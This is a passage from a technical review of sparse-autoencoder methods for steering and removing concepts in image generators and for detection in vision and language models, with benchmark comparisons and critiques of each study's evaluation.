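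The edit adds the chosen feature's direction to every patch of the object, at every step:

```
h′ = h + ρ × R × u

u:  the feature's direction, with length one
R:  the typical length of an activation vector at this step
ρ:  the strength, from 0.05 to 1.5
```

The team tested 100 changes, such as turning a wooden chair into a metal one, in ten contexts each. For comparison, they computed a direction from the difference between activations for the original prompt and for a prompt describing the result. With the best dictionary for each model, a single feature achieved 78% to 86% of the improvement that this direction gave, and disturbed the rest of the picture about as much as the direction did. Colours and textures were easier to change than shapes or states, such as whether an umbrella was open.

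The scores probably overstate how well the method works, because SigLIP 2 chose the feature, picked the best of ten strengths for each picture and also graded the result. The benchmark doesn't test random directions for comparison, and even those might raise the score slightly if only the best of ten strengths counted. Still, the gain from subtracting "dress" suggests that the choice of feature matters.

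Some autoencoders left few features to choose from. One of the 150 that Xu and colleagues trained used only 1.5% of its features, although it explained 99.97% of the variance.

### Removing styles and objects

Developers may want a generator to stop drawing something, such as nudity or a living artist's style. Researchers call this unlearning, although methods based on autoencoders leave the model's weights unchanged and only block the concept during generation.

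Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained autoencoders on activations from all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. To find the features for a concept, they compared each feature's share of the total activation with and without that concept:

```
score = share of activation with the concept − share without it
```

A feature that supplies 4% of the activation for horses and 0.5% for everything else scores 3.5 percentage points. The method then gives the highest-scoring features a negative activation wherever they are more active than average:

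```
new activation = γ × μ × f

f:  the current activation
μ:  the feature's average activation on images with the concept
γ:  a negative multiplier
```

SAeUron was tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. Removal accuracy is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognises the unwanted concept. Two other scores measure how often the classifier still recognises other concepts of the same kind and concepts of the other kind (styles when the target is an object). For styles, SAeUron averaged 97.85% over the three scores, compared with 91.17% for the best earlier method. For objects, it averaged 83.69%, well below the 94.28% for SalUn, which changes the generator's weights.

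In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) tried to improve object removal by giving each concept a single feature, so that a user has to change only that feature to remove the concept. They added a term to the training loss that rewards a chosen feature for being active when its concept appears in the prompt. This raised the average for objects by about nine percentage points over SAeUron, to 91.51%.

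These scores have a serious weakness. If an edit turns a picture of a horse into a grey smear, the classifier no longer detects a horse, so the removal counts as a success.

### What negative steering does to the picture

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) checked how often this kind of damage occurs. They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia, the SDXL Turbo autoencoders and G-SAE, a method with labelled features that they adapted from language models.

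The edits can be very large. For SAeUron and SAEmnesia, the multiplier γ ranges from −1 to −30, depending on the object. Suppose a feature's activation is 3 and its average activation on pictures of horses is 2. With γ = −10, its new activation is −10 × 2 × 3 = −60. This edit moves the vector by 63 along the feature's direction, whereas ablation would move it by 3.

The team compared activations with and without steering, using the median multiplier for each method. They also had a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, look for blobs that clashed with the surrounding style, nearly blank pictures and ghostly silhouettes:

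| Method | Values outside the normal range | Vector lengths outside the normal range | Pictures with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Qwen2-VL found artefacts in only 2% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated without intervention, and 1% of those from SDXL Turbo. Weaker steering caused less damage but did not completely remove the object.

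Cassano and colleagues attribute the artefacts to the abnormal activations. This is plausible, but the two don't correspond closely, since G-SAE has the fewest artefacts even though nearly all its vectors have abnormal lengths. Reconstruction error might also contribute to the damage for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, because the equations in this study replace each vector with its reconstruction, whereas Cywiński and Deja describe keeping the error term. It can't be the main cause overall, because the other two methods add a push to the original vectors instead of replacing them, and they also damage many pictures.

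In a sample of 150 images, 18 people found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's steered pictures and in none of the unedited ones. For the same images, Qwen2-VL flagged artefacts in 39.5% of the steered pictures and 10.0% of the unedited ones.

The main experiments cover objects. SAeUron removes styles with a multiplier of only −1, so its style edits may do less damage.

### Replacing patches instead of steering them

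If the features are good at finding an object, researchers can use them for that alone. Cassano and colleagues' alternative, patch embedding replacement, works like this at each step:

1. Mark every patch where a feature for the unwanted object is more active than average.
2. Mark the patches next to those as well.
3. Overwrite each marked patch's vector with the vector of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same picture.

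Every vector in the edited grid then comes from the generator itself, and there is no multiplier to tune. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for steering and the second is for replacement:

| Method | Pictures with artefacts | Object removed | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% → 16.3% | 87.2% → 85.4% | 85.6% → 81.1% | 74.1% → 86.6% |
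| SAEmnesia | 49.8% → 15.5% | 94.7% → 91.4% | 91.4% → 91.9% | 88.5% → 98.0% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% → 22.5% | 78.1% → 94.0% | 96.1% → 96.1% | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 61.0% → 8.0% | 13.9% → 14.4% | 85.6% → 86.1% | not measured |

Replacement reduced artefacts for all four methods, and for the first three it also preserved the picture's style better. In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's steering with replacement on 47 pairs of pictures. They preferred replacement in 885 of the 927 judgements that favoured one method. In another 231 judgements, about a fifth of the total, they rated both pictures as bad.

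The improvement depends on how well the features find the object. For SAeUron, replacement cut the artefact rate from 98.0% to 3.9% when the team removed birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and made no difference for humans. Without the neighbouring patches from the second step, SAeUron's removal accuracy fell to 49%, so the features miss some patches that carry information about the object.

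These results are good evidence that the features detect objects, and that strong negative steering is a poor way to remove those objects. They don't show that features are unsuitable for control in general, because adding a feature or changing a colour may need much weaker steering.

### Where replacement falls short

Replacement slightly lowers removal accuracy for SAeUron and SAEmnesia. On SDXL Turbo, neither method removes much. The classifier fails to recognise about 14% of the objects that nobody tried to remove, so a removal accuracy of 14% may just be its usual error rate. One likely reason for the weak removal is that Cassano and colleagues edited up.0.1, which Surkov and colleagues had linked mainly to colour, texture and style, and did not edit the block for objects.

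Replacement also gives little protection against people who try to get around the removal. Cassano and colleagues searched for short strings of text that would bring the removed object back when placed before the prompt. These strings lowered SAeUron's removal accuracy from 83.7% to 34.2% with steering and from 84.6% to 28.3% with replacement. SAEmnesia's accuracy fell to about 57% with either approach. Cywiński and Deja had reported that SAeUron lost very little accuracy under the same type of attack, so its robustness is in doubt, at least for objects.

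The best combination, G-SAE with replacement, averaged 95.33% over the three benchmark scores, compared with 94.28% for SalUn. The gap is similar to G-SAE's reported uncertainty of 1.1 points, so the two are roughly equal. Cassano and colleagues give no artefact rate for SalUn, so it is unclear which method produces cleaner pictures. Autoencoders do have practical advantages. A developer can detach one to restore the original generator, and in Cywiński and Deja's comparison, SAeUron needed 2.8 GB of memory while SalUn needed 30.8 GB.

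### Do newer methods avoid the artefacts?

Two newer methods limit the size of their edits, which should help, but neither study reports an artefact rate or how many activations leave the normal range.

In D-Scope's main experiments, the push is at most 1.5 times the length of a typical activation vector. A push of that size at right angles to a typical vector makes it about 1.8 times as long, while some vectors in the *Look But Don't Touch* experiments grew to about ten times their usual length. Even a moderate push can have side effects. In one attempt to make a dress red, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 made the dress no redder by the team's measure but nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture.

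To remove a style, D-Scope gives a single feature a negative activation instead of using this scaling. SAeUron does much the same, but D-Scope keeps the reconstruction error. With dictionaries selected for preserving other content, the edit removed the target style from 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0% of Nitro's. Using another style's feature removed it from only 3.5% and 1.2%, so the choice of feature matters. Results varied widely between styles. On SANA-Sprint, the edit removed the mosaic style every time but "neon lines" only 2.5% of the time.

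Stronger removal came with signs of general damage. In one SANA-Sprint dictionary, the right feature removed the style from 89.0% of pictures, but the wrong feature also removed it from 49.5%. Detection was easier in the same generator. A single feature separated pictures with nudity from those without, scoring 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. To remove a concept, they subtracted its features at five or ten times their current strength, but limited the average change at each step to a ratio of 0.2. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector found exposed body parts in 59 of the original pictures and one of the edited ones. With the best earlier method in their comparison, 16 pictures still had them.

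The detector doesn't measure the quality of the edited pictures. When Cassano and colleagues used SAEmnesia to remove nudity, the number of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 47 across 4,703 pictures, but Qwen2-VL found artefacts in 98% of the edited pictures. Lei and Yao show examples of clean edits. Their limit makes extreme activations less likely, but because it applies to an average, it still allows large changes on individual patches.

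Their examples also show side effects that an artefact count would miss. Removing a horse or a motorcycle sometimes produced a person with a similar shape or position. When the team removed a green truck, the green remained and spread into the background. One horse feature was also active on cats and dogs, so suppressing it could affect all three animals.

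## When do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods usually match or beat sparse autoencoders. The case for autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows in advance which concepts matter. This pattern is fairly clear for language models but harder to establish for images, because some studies leave out the most obvious simple method, and in others autoencoders beat it by very little.

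### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared more than a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the concepts from published descriptions of autoencoder features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, they collected 72 responses that contained it and 72 that did not. They used these 144 examples to train the methods that need labels.

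One of the simplest methods, difference in means, needs only a subtraction:

```
direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it
```

The dot product with this direction detects the concept, and adding a multiple of the direction steers towards it. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any grade of 0 gives a score of 0.

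| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

In detection, sparse autoencoders trailed difference in means mostly because of the feature descriptions. Choosing the feature with labelled examples closed 90% of the gap, but anyone with those examples could use difference in means instead. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

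Choosing features this way did not improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered worse than the features, so a direction that detects a concept well can be poor at producing it.

### Choosing better features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, these features steered better than any other method that edits activations. At another layer, they reached 90.7% of the best method's score. Most features were good at either responding to a concept or producing it, and only a few were good at both. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) raised steering scores further by choosing features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most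 correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels as well. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball":

1. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active.
2. They looked for tags that this share could predict, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common each tag is.
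3. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the output.
4. They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, then chose a steering strength for each pair.

On Gemma 2 9B, features labelled from several of the forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. This was a large improvement for autoencoder features, which had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on this model, compared with about 0.6 for LoRA.

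The paper's full title claims that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but the comparison is uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA and difference-in-means scores from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA and difference in means might have scored higher on the tags too. Keeping only the best pairs shows that some features steer well, but a user may not find such a feature for the concept they want. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

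Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that features underperformed in AxBench because it used the same steering strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the labels and the choice of features are more likely explanations.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that autoencoders are good at listing concepts nobody specified, and that detection and steering are the wrong tasks to judge them on. Both tasks start from a known concept, so researchers can collect examples of it and train a method on them directly.

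Sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods in a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an autoencoder on vectors that represent headlines, picked the features that best predicted engagement and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or working from the original vectors.

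Unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work than in detection. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can label which headlines are about protests themselves and test the idea without the feature. When the feature is used as a detector, every protest headline it misses is an error.

Peng and colleagues also point out that features can't contain more information than the activations they come from, and they use this to explain why autoencoders lose at detection. But a linear classifier can't use everything in an activation, so autoencoders might still help by putting some of the information into a more usable form. In language models, they mostly haven't helped. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Kantamneni and colleagues of 113 classification tasks, in which features gave no advantage even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong.

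A critic could accept the distinction and still think autoencoders are of limited use if the most important problems involve known concepts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this view and reply that many fields need to find unknown concepts.

### Discovering the traits of insects

Biologists use physical traits, such as the shape of a wing, to study how species live, but recording traits by hand is slow. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, used an autoencoder to find candidate traits without a list of what to look for. They trained 24,576 features on DINOv2's patch tokens from BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect photographs, and then followed these steps:

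1. For each species, they calculated each feature's share of all strong activations, and did the same for the genus.
2. They kept features whose share passed a threshold in both and was higher in the species than in the genus.
3. They drew boxes around the patches where these features were active.
4. A multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, described what the boxed parts had in common in three images.

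For example, with a threshold of 0.3%, a feature with a 1.2% share in a species and a 0.5% share in its genus would pass. For 19,000 images, the method produced about 80,000 descriptions, such as "Wing: Transparent, elongated, with visible veins".

Three experts rated 30 descriptions from each version of the method on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.91 with the boxes and 3.15 when the language model was given three images without them. In a test with a stricter threshold, boxes raised the rating from 3.15 to 3.58 for the 72-billion-parameter language model, but only from 2.85 to 2.90 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

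These ratings show that it helps to tell a good language model where to look, but not that an autoencoder has to choose the place. Boxes based on DINOv2's raw neurons, or on clusters of similar patches, would be a fairer comparison, but Pahuja and colleagues report neither. They compare their boxes with Grad-CAM, an older method for highlighting the pixels behind a classification, but only through an example. The raters were also co-authors of the paper, and the language model without boxes described the whole insect, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

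The raters judged whether a description matched the picture, but not whether the trait distinguished the species from its relatives. A leg that is "thin, elongated, light brown, segmented" could belong to many species. The descriptions also seem to add little to the species names. Fine-tuning BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, on names and traits raised its accuracy on photographs of insects in the wild from 34.8% to 39.9%. Fine-tuning on names alone raised it to 39.6%.

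In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with raw neurons in DINOv2. They looked for features that were active on all the ImageNet classes in one branch of the WordNet hierarchy and on no others. A branch could be a single class or a wider group, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 features passed (about one in a thousand), compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the 61,440 neurons. Like the MonoSemanticity score, this test may favour sparse features over neurons and random vectors, but the dictionary still contained many more of these groups.

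### Classifying unfamiliar images

Other methods have outperformed sparse autoencoders on several vision tasks involving known concepts. Linear probes recognised bird attributes better than matched autoencoder features, an earlier defence against misleading words beat feature ablation on two of three benchmarks, and SalUn removed objects from generated images more reliably than the autoencoder-based SAeUron.

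Olson and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained one linear classifier on an encoder's final image vector, which makes it an ordinary linear probe, and another on the autoencoder features of the same vector. Both learned from ImageNet photographs, and the team then tested them on four collections with the same kinds of object but different images:

| Encoder and input | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Art and cartoons |
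|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original vector | 83.2% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2, features | 83.8% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| CLIP, original vector | 79.7% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% |
| CLIP, features | 81.9% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% |
| ResNet, original vector | 80.1% | 68.6% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 27.3% |
| ResNet, features | 78.3% | 66.4% | 25.4% | 2.6% | 23.2% |

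On unfamiliar images, sparse autoencoder features improve performance in five of the 12 comparisons by Olson and colleagues, but the average over the four collections falls for every encoder, by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for ResNet, an older convolutional network. The team still concludes that the features improve performance on such images, but notes that more tuning might have improved the linear probes.

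Autoencoders trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original vectors, so the larger number of inputs can't fully explain the remaining gains. Sparsity itself seems to help on some images.

Olson and colleagues also steered the image generator Stable Diffusion by adding a feature's direction to the output of its text encoder. The steered pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.228 to the prompt with the feature's name added, and 0.216 to the prompt without it. The team did not compare steering with the simplest way to get an elderly person in a picture, which is to write "elderly" in the prompt given to Stable Diffusion.

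### Finding defects in products

Factories want to detect defects in products for which they have no labelled examples. Nanaumi, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2026), in *SPG*, trained on labelled defects in one collection of products and tested on another. They first trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on patch tokens, then learned two "guide" vectors, one for normal patches and one for defects. Each guide is a weighted sum of dictionary directions, with no negative weights and a penalty that keeps many of them at zero. The method compares every patch x with both guides:

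```
a = cos(x, defect guide)
b = cos(x, normal guide)

probability of a defect = exp(a / T) / ( exp(a / T) + exp(b / T) )
```

With the team's setting of T = 0.07, similarities of 0.30 to the defect guide and 0.23 to the normal one give a probability of 73%. The formula can also be written with a single set of weights w:

```
probability of a defect = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −w · x / ‖x‖ ) )

w = ( defect guide / its length − normal guide / its length ) / T
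```

This is a linear probe on patch vectors of length one. The only difference is that SPG has to build its weights from dictionary directions. The natural baseline is the same probe without that restriction, or a difference in means between defective and normal patches. Nanaumi and colleagues report neither, and compare SPG with methods that match CLIP's image vectors to text. The table shows how well each method separates defective from normal pixels and images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

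| Method | MVTec, pixels | VisA, pixels | MVTec, images | VisA, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in each column | 92.0 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 85.8 |
| SPG with DINOv3 | 92.3 | 96.0 | 91.4 | 80.2 |
| SPG with CLIP | 89.9 | 94.7 | 79.3 | 82.6 |

SPG leads by 0.3 points on pixels, but only with DINOv3. With CLIP, it falls behind the best earlier methods in every column, so the lead may be due to the newer encoder.

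The dictionary does let researchers see what the defect guide responds to. Some of its features are active on cracks and missing parts in many kinds of product. But the two guides together use 211 features in one version and 644 in the other, which is a lot for a person to check.

### Fine-tuning CLIP without losing its features

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it better at ImageNet but often worse on sketches, art and other unfamiliar images. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tried to prevent this by making CLIP reuse the features it already has. Their method, SAE-FT, trains an autoencoder on the original CLIP's image vectors and adds two penalties during fine-tuning:

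```
loss = classification loss
       + λ₁ × ‖ Δr − W_dec Δs ‖²
       + λ₂ × (total activation of newly active features) / (number of features)

Δr: change in the image vector        Δs: change in the feature activations
```

The first penalty discourages changes that the dictionary can't represent, and the second discourages features that were inactive on the same image before fine-tuning. Features that were already active can still become stronger or weaker. To recognise a fire truck, for example, CLIP could strengthen its "ladder" feature and weaken "red paint". The finished model doesn't need the autoencoder.

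Unlike Nanaumi and colleagues, this team tested the obvious alternative, which is to penalise the squared length of Δr and ignore features altogether. The third column is the average over four collections of unfamiliar images, and the last is an F1 score for wildlife photographs under changed conditions:

| Method | ImageNet | Unfamiliar images | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 11.0 |
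| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 35.6 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 81.7% | 64.4% | 33.1 |
| StarFT, which also trains the text encoder | 82.9% | 64.4% | 37.1 |
| Plain penalty on Δr | 82.8% | 64.5% | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 38.1 |

On unfamiliar images, SAE-FT beat the plain penalty by 0.1 points, which is no more than its variation between runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain over direct penalties marginal. On wildlife images, SAE-FT beat the plain penalty by 3.4 points and ordinary fine-tuning by 2.5, but its score varied by 1.6 points across three runs. On satellite images, SAE-FT and the plain penalty tied.

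The wildlife result makes sense if the original model needs to change a lot. CLIP performs very badly on these photographs without fine-tuning. The plain penalty discourages every change, while SAE-FT allows large changes in the strength of existing features.

SAE-FT also lets researchers see what fine-tuning changed, but they could also learn this by fine-tuning with the simpler plain penalty and using the autoencoder afterwards. The original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and after SAE-FT the "pirate ship" feature was stronger than the "schooner" feature. The original dictionary left 25% of the variance unexplained in the model trained with SAE-FT and 23% in the one trained with the plain penalty, so it describes both about equally well.
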